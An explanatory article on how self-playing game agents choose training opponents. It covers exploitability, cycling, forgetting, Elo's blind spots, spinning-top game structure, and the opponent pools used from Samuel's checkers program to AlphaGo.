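# How game-playing agents' training opponents are chosen, and how that choice shapes what they learn

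## What is an opponent schedule, and why does a self-playing agent need one?

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies of itself. Arthur Samuel used it for a checkers program in 1959, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon later reached expert level at backgammon with it, and the Go and chess programs of the 2010s combined it with search to surpass the best human players. The method needs no human teacher or ready-made opponent, but it does need a rule for picking opponents, because a program that has trained for a while exists in many versions. The learner could play the newest version, older saved versions, or perhaps other programs that trained alongside it. The opponent schedule is the set of rules for which of these the learner plays, how often, and when one version replaces another.

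### Games, policies and learning from results

Most work on schedules concerns two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A common scoring gives the winner +1, the loser −1 and both players 0 for a draw, so the two scores add up to zero. The agent is the program that plays, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick moves. The policy uses what the agent can observe (the board, or its own cards and the bets so far) to assign a probability to each available move. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its numerical parameters. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those parameters, which can serve as an opponent whose policy never changes.

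The agent improves by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple modern version for an online strategy game of conquest on a grid. One network plays both sides of a batch of games. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no credit for anything during the game. The training algorithm uses the results to estimate the advantage of each move, meaning how much better the game went than the network had predicted from that position. It then makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how far one update can shift the policy. The updated network then plays the next batch.

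This procedure doesn't measure whether a move is good in general. The agent becomes more likely to play a reckless attack that works against a careless opponent, even if a careful opponent would refute it. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) state formally that an algorithm can directly maximise an agent's expected result only against a particular opponent or distribution of opponents. Somebody has to supply that distribution, and they do so with an opponent schedule.

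How much the choice matters depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, start from the easy case, a transitive game, in which every agent has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between two ratings. The agent that does best against one opponent then does best against all of them. Even here some opponents make better teachers. Under the Elo system familiar from chess, the probability that A beats B is

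P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the ratings and α is a positive constant. The slope of this curve is αP(1 − P). At an even match that comes to 0.25α, and at a 99% win rate to about 0.01α, so a small improvement in the learner changes its results roughly 25 times less against the weak opponent than against an equal. Copies of the learner are always near its own level, which is the classic argument for self-play.

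The hard case is a non-transitive game, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the textbook example, and Balduzzi and colleagues say such cycles also arise often in poker and StarCraft. In these games, a single training step can make an agent better against one opponent and worse against another. Developers still want the agent to get stronger, "but against whom is unclear".

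### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory offers a way to judge a policy that does not depend on which opponents are available. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone. The policies may be randomised, and in rock-paper-scissors they must be. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy earns on average at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. That value is the average score the player's side earns when both sides play the equilibrium.

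Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the first player's average score when the first player uses policy π₁ and the second uses π₂. Rudolph and colleagues then define

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ].

The first term is the most that any opponent can win from the first seat against π₂. The second is the lowest score that any opponent in the second seat can force on π₁. Half the difference is the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) obtains the same quantity by subtracting the policy's worst-case score in each seat from the value of the game for that seat, then averaging over the seats.

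Rock-paper-scissors, scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, is small enough to work out by hand. The value of the game is 0 and both players have the same role, so a policy's exploitability is the best score any reply can get against it.

| Policy (rock / paper / scissors) | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
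| 50 / 25 / 25 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 33⅓ / 33⅓ / 33⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, paper beats rock half of the time, ties with paper a quarter of the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. By symmetry, the mix averages −0.25 against paper when the players switch seats, so the formula gives ½ [0.25 − (−0.25)] = 0.25.

Rock-paper-scissors also shows why the choice of training opponents matters. A learner that meets only rock will learn to play paper every time. It then scores a perfect +1 in training but has an exploitability of 1, the same as the always-rock opponent it beats. The uniform mix cannot lose on average to anyone, but it also gains nothing on average against a player who always chooses rock. An agent with low exploitability loses little on average to any opponent, but it may not take full advantage of weak ones.

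Computing exploitability exactly requires searching the whole tree of possible games, which is infeasible for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. In large games, researchers instead freeze the agent and train a second one to beat it. The second agent's winnings are a lower bound on the first's exploitability. Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is better at chess.

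### The parts of a schedule

An opponent schedule has three parts. Admission rules determine which checkpoints and other agents enter the opponent pool. Sampling weights set how often the learner plays each member. Replacement and reset rules determine when a member leaves the pool and when a learner restarts from earlier or fresh parameters.

Straka and colleagues fit these parts into training by dividing it into two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy by reinforcement learning against whatever opponents it receives. The outer loop builds the pool, weights its members and decides when to add new ones. On their account, the well-known methods differ mainly in the outer loop. The inner loop is much the same everywhere apart from the network's design and its regularisation (terms in the training objective that, for instance, keep the policy from becoming too predictable). In latest-self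 play, the outer loop is almost trivial because the only opponent is the current version of the agent. Researchers disagree about whether the outer loop is essential in the other methods. Straka and colleagues trained their own agent without an outer loop, and it topped the public rankings of its game.

The two loops are not fully independent, however, because a schedule that suits one inner loop may not suit another. *A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with the board game Othello, in which one learning algorithm did best when trained through self-play and another did better when trained against a fixed opponent.

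Hernandez and colleagues wrote their framework because researchers were using the word "self-play" for different things. Some reserved it for play against the latest version, while others included past versions. The framework covers both with three objects:

- the menagerie, which is their name for the opponent pool;
- the policy sampling distribution, Ω, which gives the probability of drawing each member as an opponent;
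- the gating function or curator, G, which decides whether the current policy enters the menagerie and which members leave it.

Training starts with a menagerie that holds only the untrained policy. Before each game, Ω draws the opponents. The learner plays, the inner loop updates its parameters, and G revises the menagerie before the next draw. (The name "gating function" is broader than the gate found in some Go programs, a test match that a new network must win before it replaces the old one. A gate of that sort is one possible G.)

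These terms can describe familiar schedules. Let π be the current policy and π° the menagerie, with M members ordered from oldest to newest. In latest-self play, Ω gives π a probability of 1 and G(π°, π) = {π}, so each new version replaces the previous one. For a pool of past selves, one common choice is G(π°, π) = π° ∪ {π} with Ω = Uniform(δM, M), which keeps every version and uses δ, a number between 0 and 1, to set how much of the past to ignore. With 100 members and δ = 0.5, the learner plays only the newer half, each member in about 2% of games. With δ = 0 it plays its whole history, and with δ = 1 only the most recent entry. A third schedule trains a population of agents at once, matches each with opponents of similar Elo rating, drops the weak agents and adds altered copies of the rest.

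Hernandez and colleagues define the ideal policy as the one with the highest expected reward across all the policies an opponent could use. Nobody can train against all of them, so the framework uses the pool as a small stand-in for the full set, assuming that such a stand-in exists. A policy can meet this ideal and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock and mixing uniformly both score 0 when averaged evenly over every possible opponent, but always choosing rock loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper, while mixing uniformly breaks even on average against anyone. A pool can therefore be a fair sample of possible opponents and still lack the one that best exploits the agent.

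G adds and removes opponents, but none of the three objects covers how the learner itself restarts. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes an explicit initialisation step, in which a new policy may start from random parameters, a pre-trained network or the previous policy. The survey also represents the sampling weights as a matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the probability that policy i plays policy j while policy i is training. Under latest-self play, each row has a single 1, in the previous policy's column. Under uniform sampling from the past, row i has 1/(i − 1) in each of the first i − 1 columns, so the fifth policy plays each of its four predecessors in a quarter of its games.

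Two other kinds of schedule are the league and the computed mixture. A league, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II agent AlphaStar, trains several agents in different roles. Some of them are exploiters, which are trained to find weaknesses in other members and need not be robust themselves. Computed mixtures come from a family of methods called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). These methods record how the pool's members score against each other, solve that table as a game, often for its Nash equilibrium, and train the next agent against the resulting mixture of members.

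| Schedule | Who enters the pool | How often the learner plays each member | Replacement or reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-self play | Only the current version | Always the current version | Each version replaces the last; the learner continues |
| Pool of past selves | Checkpoints of one learner | Evenly, or with more weight on recent or difficult ones | Old members usually stay; the learner continues |
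| League | Checkpoints of several learners in different roles | By a separate rule for each role | Depends on the role; some learners may restart |
| Computed mixture | A new approximate best response each round | By the solution of the table of results | Old members stay, frozen; each round trains a new policy |

### Why a win rate needs named opponents

A win rate depends on the opponent as well as the agent, so it is not enough for comparing schedules. In latest-self play, the learner's win rate against its training opponent stays at 50% throughout training, counting draws as half, because it is playing a copy of itself. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, therefore freeze a checkpoint after every update and play all pairs against each other. In an ideal run, every checkpoint would beat all the earlier ones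 and lose to all the later ones, which a single win rate could not show.

Averaging results over many opponents does not solve the problem, because the average depends on which opponents are in the pool. Consider a pool of rock, paper and scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If each policy plays every member of the pool, including itself, all three average 0. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock's average to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25, although neither policy has changed and the pool contains no new way of playing.

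An agent's win rate can vary widely with its opponents. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), an agent for a card game that usually has four players won 90.1% of its games against random play, 64.8% against a simple greedy strategy and 43.5% against a stronger hand-written strategy called Smart. With four players, an even share of wins would be 25%, so even 43.5% need not be a poor result, but readers can't judge that without knowing how many players were in each game.

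A policy's result against one strong opponent also doesn't show how much it could lose to a worst-case opponent. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a miniature poker game that researchers can solve exactly. The agent lost an average of 0.72 per game to a policy from CFR+, an algorithm that converges towards equilibrium. Against a worst-case opponent it would have lost about 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats, which is about as much as an agent that picked its moves at random would have lost (2.37).

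## How can an agent satisfy its schedule and still be weak?

Under a schedule, the learner has to beat its latest version or score well on average against the pool. It can do either and still be highly exploitable. Researchers in competitive coevolution encountered most of the reasons in the 1990s. In competitive coevolution, a computer keeps a population of candidate players, scores each one in games against rivals that are evolving at the same time, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the winners. This method is cruder than reinforcement learning, but in both, a player's score can change because its opponents have changed. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) still traces cycling, forgetting and training collapse to scores that drift with the opponents.

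### Cycling

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors trains each new version until it is a best response to the previous one. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version wins all its games against its predecessor, yet every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

Cycles can also trap a learner in games where real improvement is possible. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) studied this problem in an abstract domain because it is hard to tell whether a realistic game contains such cycles. In their domain, which became known as the numbers game, a player is a number or a list of numbers, and higher is better. Suppose that each player has two numbers, and a match compares only the first numbers or only the second numbers, whichever are closer together.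 Then (1, 6) beats (4, 5), because the second numbers are closer and 6 is more than 5. By the same rule, (4, 5) beats (2, 4), and (2, 4) beats (1, 6). A player at (7, 7) would beat all three, but a learner that only has to beat its last opponent may circle among them without ever reaching (7, 7). Bucci and Pollack proved in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* that a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles the numbers game.

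Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, observed a cycle in a more realistic task. They evolved controllers for two small wheeled robots in a walled arena, mostly in simulation. The predator had a camera, while the prey had only short-range sensors but could move twice as fast. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 time steps, and otherwise the prey scored 1. Each side had a population of 100, and each robot played the best opponents of the ten previous generations.

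Broadly, predators either chased the prey or waited and struck when it came close, while prey either sat still near a wall or kept moving fast. Chasing caught prey that sat still, moving fast defeated the chase, waiting caught fast-moving prey, and sitting still defeated a predator that waited. In the best of ten runs, the prey adopted fast movement at generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. To measure progress, Nolfi and Floreano played the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all 100 generations. Averaged over the ten runs, the scores did not rise. A pool of opponents from ten recent generations evidently didn't go back far enough to stop the cycle.

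### Forgetting

Even without a cycle in the game, a learner can lose a skill that its current opponents no longer test. Consider a version of the numbers game in which the players compare only the number, first or second, on which they differ most. A learner at (9, 5) beats an opponent at (6, 5) on the first number. If an update moves the learner to (10, 2), it still beats that opponent on the first number, so the drop from 5 to 2 doesn't affect the result. But the learner now loses to an opponent at (9, 4), which it would have beaten before the update.

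In a large game, a learner can lose a skill even when losing it slightly lowers its win rate. If opponents try an early rush in one game out of a thousand, a learner that goes from always stopping the rush to never stopping it loses only 0.1 percentage points of its overall win rate. A small gain elsewhere outweighs that loss. Opponents are likely to stop rushing because the learner defends well, which can leave the learner without the practice it needs to maintain its defence.

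One remedy is to keep old opponents. Nolfi and Floreano tried a "hall of fame", a technique of Rosin and Belew that saves the best player of every generation as a future opponent. Each robot met ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations. Scores against the full history rose steadily, and the robots refined their strategies instead of switching between them as before. But their advantage in head-to-head matches against robots from the first experiment was smaller than those scores suggested.

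The result changed when Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera too. Ordinary coevolution then made steady progress, and its robots tended to beat the ones trained with the hall of fame, although results varied a lot between runs. They attribute this to the hall of fame's growing archive, which draws practice away from current opponents. By generation 100, only about one in ten of a robot's opponents came from the last ten generations. A large archive therefore helps protect old skills but leaves fewer games for learning new ones.

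### Averaging

A learner that plays every opponent in its pool can still be weak against some of them. Suppose ten opponents each get an equal share of the games. One policy wins 95% of its games against nine of them and none against the tenth. Another policy wins 80% against all ten.

| Policy | Against nine members | Against the tenth | Average | Worst case in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 95% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |
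| Even | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A policy that wins 95% of its games against nine opponents and none against the tenth has a higher average under the schedule than one that wins 80% against all ten, so reinforcement learning that maximises the average will favour it. Yet anyone who can copy the tenth opponent will beat it every time. The even policy averages higher only if the tenth opponent gets more than about 16% of the games, because 95% of the remaining 84% is roughly 80%. In a larger pool, always losing to one opponent lowers the average even less. A policy that wins 95% against 99 members and 0% against one still averages 94.05%.

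*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms. The schedule picks a set of agents to beat, and the learning algorithm searches for any policy that beats them, so it can find a very weak one. The paper cites the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the team game Dota 2, as an example from a large project.

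### Shared blind spots

Giving more games to the difficult opponents fixes the averaging problem only if an opponent in the pool exploits the learner's weakness. Imagine a game in which the first player begins by going left or right, and going right wins unless the second player makes the one correct reply. If every member of the pool goes left, a learner that has learned the reply and one that hasn't will get identical results, however many games they play and however many checkpoints the pool holds. Attacks on superhuman Go programs later exploited positions that the programs had rarely or never met in training.

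Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. In a pool that contains only rock and paper, paper looks like the better strategy. Adding scissors would reveal a cycle, but no statistic computed from the games between rock and paper can show that scissors exists. Without some assumption about the game's structure, they write, results from a finite population do not support strong conclusions about the whole game.

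Blind spots can also reinforce themselves. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, divide the positions of a game into two regions, X and Y. If most games go into X, a player gains by specialising in X, even at the expense of its play in Y. It then also gains by steering games into X. When two players, A and B, are both learning, A's choice of X rewards B for specialising in X, which gives B a reason to choose X as well. But A also has a reason to avoid X if B is strong there. Blair and Pollack argue that the structure of the game determines which incentive is stronger.

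Nolfi and Floreano ran an early version of the worst-case test. They froze the best predators and prey from their experiments and evolved a new opponent against each one from scratch. In the simple arena, and in the variants with better sensors or several environments, the new opponents always reached optimal or nearly optimal scores, even when the frozen agent came from a run whose scores against opponents from its own history had risen steadily. Each new opponent did well only against the agent it had evolved to beat and others like it.

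Nolfi and Floreano concluded that if no single strategy is good against everything, switching to whatever beats the current opponent may be the best a population can do, so a cycle is not necessarily a failure. The argument fits their robots, whose small networks had no built-in way to randomise. It is weaker for agents that can mix strategies, since every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium mixture.

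### Opponents that are too weak or too strong

A learner gains little from playing an opponent when the result is almost certain in advance. Its rating levels off if its opponents are very weak or very strong. A learner that wins one game in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of winning even once in a batch of 100 games. If it is rewarded only for winning, most batches give it no way to tell better moves from worse ones.

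*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) measured the effect. Pollack and Blair trained a backgammon network by hill-climbing. At each step they copied the current champion, added random noise to the copy's 3,980 weights, and played the two against each other. If the copy won, they shifted the champion 5% of the way towards it. They saved the champions of generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 and trained new networks against each as a fixed opponent. In these runs, the new network's current champion and its altered copy both played the fixed opponent with the same dice, and the current champion changed only if it lost all its games and the copy won all of its own.

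Against the weakest fixed opponent, learning was fast at first and slowed as the learner began to win most games. Against the strongest, it started very slowly and sped up as the win rate approached 50%. Using the champion as the opponent worked better than using any of the three fixed opponents, averaged over four runs each. An even match helps for the same reason as on the Elo curve. If p is the chance of winning one game and the two results are independent, the champion loses and the copy wins in a fraction p(1 − p) of pairs, which is also largest at 50%.

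Nolfi and Floreano found a case in which the selection signal vanished. They first evolved predator and prey robots together in an arena with 13 obstacles, where the robots sensed each other by lamplight. They then froze the best prey and evolved new predators against them from scratch. In 8 of 10 runs, the best of the new predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time, because nearly all the early predators scored zero and selection had no basis for choosing among them. Predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught the best prey at least 25% of the time in 9 of 10 runs, so the frozen prey could be beaten but were too good for beginners.

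If difficult opponents stay in the pool, a schedule that always picks the one the learner loses to most may pick one that the learner cannot yet learn from. Latest-self play avoids this problem because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, but it is subject to the cycling and forgetting described above.

### Mutually convenient mediocrity

Evenly matched agents can also stop improving when they settle into play that tests neither of them. Suppose two copies of an agent play safe and always draw. A fully learned attacking plan would win 70% of its games against safe play, but a half-learned version wins 40% and loses 60%. Small updates towards the attack therefore lower the agent's score, so the copies keep playing safe.

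Pollack and Blair named such outcomes "mediocre stable states". They model training as a second game between a teacher that tries to expose weaknesses and a student that tries to avoid correction. In self-play, the same agent plays both roles. Correction stops if the players draw every game, keep to one familiar style, or take turns throwing games with bad early moves, because the training rule changes nothing when the score is even. These states are equilibria of the training process, but not necessarily of the game. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) credits a 1998 paper by Ficici and Pollack with describing a similar dilemma, in which either one side of an arms race collapses or both sides stabilize and stop innovating.

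Backgammon seems to resist this, and Pollack and Blair used that resistance to explain why self-play worked so well for TD-Gammon. Draws are impossible, the dice push games into positions that neither player chose, and the lead changes hands often. In games that their best network played against itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, so nearly every move could still improve or hurt a player's chances.

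Pollack and Blair's evidence is that even hill-climbing reached a decent standard. Their first successful network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong public program, and the best ones won about 45%. They took this to be roughly the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) tested those 1992 networks against Pubeval and found that they did substantially better, so the learning algorithm mattered more than Pollack and Blair had allowed. Their account of backgammon could still be right, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not run the same algorithm on a comparable game without dice.

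### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

These examples don't show how much of a real game is cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues use a function φ(v, w) to give the score of agent v against agent w, with φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). They prove that, under mild conditions, any such function is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. In the transitive part, the score is the difference between the two agents' ratings, f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, every agent's average score over all opponents is zero, so its wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others.

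With a finite set of agents, one can work out the split by hand. Suppose A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 65%. Scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1 gives this table.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| C | +0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |

Each agent's average is its rating. On ratings alone, A should score +0.1 against B and +0.2 against C, and B should score +0.1 against C. Subtracting these predictions from the table leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.5. This cyclic part is much larger than the transitive part, which the ratings predict.

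The theorem holds for every game of this kind, but it does not give the size of the cyclic part in Go or StarCraft. That size also depends on which agents go into the average and how much weight each gets.

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game as their example of a purely cyclic game. An agent is a point in a disc around the origin, and the score is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁,

which equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre times the sine of the angle from v to w. The best response to any opponent other than the centre is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from it. Four best responses in a row lead all the way round and back to the start. The centre ties with everyone and is the equilibrium, while an agent's exploitability grows in proportion to its distance from the centre.

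Learning in small steps does no better. The direction that most improves v against a copy of itself is (v₂, −v₁), which is at right angles to the line from the centre to v. An agent that follows this direction moves around the disc and slightly outwards. With step size η, each step multiplies its distance from the centre by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, an agent that starts well inside the disc is about 64% farther from the centre after 100 steps and about 64% more exploitable, even though every step improved it against the latest version.

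The disc game is a toy example, but *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) shows that a change of coordinates turns any finite symmetric zero-sum game into a sum of disc games. Whether the circular motion in these disc games matters in practice depends on their size and on the strength of the agents that cycle in them.

### Spinning tops and the size of the pool

Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that cycles are most common among strategies of middling strength. They picture a game as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies at that strength beat each other in cycles. There are few very bad strategies, because it is hard to lose consistently, even on purpose. In the middle, a huge number of styles counter one another. Towards the top, style matters less and the cycles shrink. They call games with this shape Games of Skill.

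"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves part of its account of how games are structured, namely that very long cycles of strategies exist. The proof uses strategies that each signal an identity number through their early moves. Each strategy reads its opponent's number, looks up the assigned result in a shared table, and plays to produce it. If each player can send n bits while both can still win, then any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies can occur in the game, including one long cycle. In tic-tac-toe n is 5.58, enough for any table of 47 strategies. In Go the players can signal by placing stones on their own halves of the board, which gives at least 1,000 bits and a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

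No sensible player would use these strategies, and the proof does not show that strong policies form cycles. But it does count against the simple fix of making agents lose to particular opponents in the hope of covering a cycle, because there are far too many ways to lose and most are useless for training.

To derive a pool size, Czarnecki and colleagues simplify the top into layers. Any strategy beats all strategies in the layers below its own, and cycles occur only within a layer. Their training rule is a bounded form of fictitious play, which means repeatedly learning a response to earlier opponents. Each new strategy must beat every member of the pool, and it then replaces one of them. They prove that this converges if the pool is at least as large as the widest layer. Once the pool has a member above the widest layer, the pool only needs to be as large as its strongest member's layer.

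Suppose rock, paper, scissors had a fourth strategy, Master, that beats the other three. With only one opponent in the pool, the learner can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever, since each counts as an improvement on the last. If the pool holds rock and paper, only Master beats both. The theorem calls for a pool of three, which is sufficient but may be more than necessary.

The guarantee depends on the learner beating every member of the pool. If it only has to score above zero on average, paper passes against a pool of rock and paper because it beats rock and draws with paper. If each newcomer also replaces the oldest member, a pool of two can keep cycling without reaching Master.

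Real games do not have such clean layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies into looser clusters. They compute an equilibrium over all the strategies, take the strategies played in it as the first cluster, remove them and repeat. If the pool contains one whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. The practical advice is for the pool to cover the styles of play near the learner's current strength. Agents that begin with knowledge of human games, or that use search, should need less coverage because they start higher up the spinning top, where it is narrower.

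"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested the spinning-top shape on nine games. For the board games, it used about 1,000 agents per game: search programs of varying depth, along with some that tried to lose. The simulated training repeatedly replaced the oldest agent in the pool with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled in every game. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the strongest strategies in almost all cases. No pool size helped in the disc game, while a pool of one was enough in a game built from Elo ratings.

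The evidence for large games is much thinner. The eight board games were tic-tac-toe and a reversed version of it, Connect Four, and Hex, Go and Quoridor on boards no larger than 4×4. The ninth game was StarCraft II, represented by the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's league. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that these results reflect the shape of AlphaStar's training population, which may differ from the shape of the game itself. The league's early agents form a narrow base partly because every later agent trained to beat them.

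Some games also did not fit the hypothesis. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters grow larger towards the top because good play requires mixing over more and more allocations. Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game, has a similar shape. The prediction that stronger agents need smaller pools may therefore not hold for games of hidden information. Even for a game that does fit, nobody can compute the width of its widest layer without searching the whole game tree. The hypothesis therefore explains why a pool of moderate size could be enough, but developers cannot use it to calculate what size they need.

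### How Elo ratings hide the problem

Developers often track training with Elo ratings computed from games within the pool. Because Elo predicts results from rating differences alone, it can represent the transitive part of a game but not a cycle. Fitting ratings to an equal number of games between each pair of A, B and C from the table above puts A about 35 points above B, and B about 35 points above C. These ratings predict that A will beat C in 60% of games, but A wins 35%.

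An agent's rating can inflate if each version is rated only by a match against the previous one. Suppose the versions follow a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each beats the previous one 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gain of about 191 Elo points. After three steps, the learner has gained 573 points but is playing the same policy as at the start. A full round robin removes the inflation by rating all three versions equally, but the ratings still do not show that each version loses 75% of its games against one of the others.

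Elo can mislead even without cycles. If A beats B in 75% of games and B beats C in 75%, Elo predicts that A beats C in 90%. In a real game, the figure might be 76%. The players still have a consistent order, but the rating gap between A and C is smaller than the sum of the other two gaps. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are often like this, and proposes giving each player two numbers, u and v, with the chance that player i beats player j depending on uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. This expression is a disc game, and the Elo curve converts its value to a probability. If every v equals 1, the expression reduces to uᵢ − uⱼ and the system is ordinary Elo. Other values can represent either a consistent ranking or a cycle.

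The same work proves that one can break a table of results into several such disc games, at most one of which is a consistent ranking. A developer can then check whether the largest component is a ranking or a cycle, which a single column of Elo ratings would not show. Both kinds of rating use only games between agents in the table, so neither will reveal a blind spot that every agent shares.

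## Which opponents did AlphaGo and its successors train against?

DeepMind changed how it chose training opponents with each major version of its Go program. AlphaGo's policy network played against a pool of its earlier versions. In AlphaGo Zero, the last network to win a test match played itself to generate the training games. AlphaZero dropped the test match and used its newest network. Checkers and backgammon programs had used test matches and play against the newest version decades earlier.

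### Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that with 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to beat its programmer. One version of the program scored positions with a weighted sum of features and trained through games between two copies, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, which Samuel hoped would get it out of a dead end.

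In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. A single lucky win was enough to pass bad weights on to Beta, so in the next series Alpha had to win a majority of games before Beta took its weights. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in that series, lost 4 and drew 6. These figures don't isolate the effect of the stricter requirement, because the learning rule had changed in several other ways and a programming error stopped Beta from taking Alpha's weights for part of the series.

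TD-Gammon used no gate to decide when a new version became the opponent. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes a network that chose the moves for both sides and updated its weights after every move, so its opponent was always the current version, even within a game. The weights were random at first, and early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Version 2.1 nevertheless lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by only one point over 40 games.

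Like Pollack and Blair, Tesauro partly credited the dice. Without dice, a network that plays itself may see only a narrow range of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that holds up only against itself. Tesauro expected that games like chess and Go would need another source of randomness, such as random starting positions or moves drawn from a probability distribution.

### AlphaGo's pool of earlier networks

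In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. They first used supervised learning to train a network to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions. They then copied its weights into a second network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning.

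In each training iteration, the current version of the second network played 128 games against an earlier version drawn at random from a pool. The pool started with the supervised network, and the current version joined it every 500 iterations. Training ran for 10,000 iterations over one day, so the pool grew to about 20 versions. If every member was equally likely to be drawn, the supervised network was the opponent in about 18% of training games, and the last version to join before training ended was the opponent in about 0.25%.

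Silver and colleagues write that choosing opponents at random "stabilizes training by preventing overfitting to the current policy". A network that plays only against its latest copy could learn moves that work against that copy but fail against other opponents. This explanation is plausible, but they report no run without the opponent pool, so how much the pool contributed to AlphaGo's strength is unknown.

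The trained network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised network. Without using search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% of its games against Pachi. The Pachi result is better evidence of general strength because the training pool included the supervised network but not Pachi.

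When Silver and colleagues added search, however, the supervised network guided it better than the reinforcement-learning network did, even though the supervised network was the weaker player on its own. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses a policy network to suggest which moves to try. Each move gets a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If two moves look equally good so far and have probabilities of 95% and 1%, the search will try the first about 95 times as often as the second. Silver and colleagues presume that the network trained on human games worked better because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

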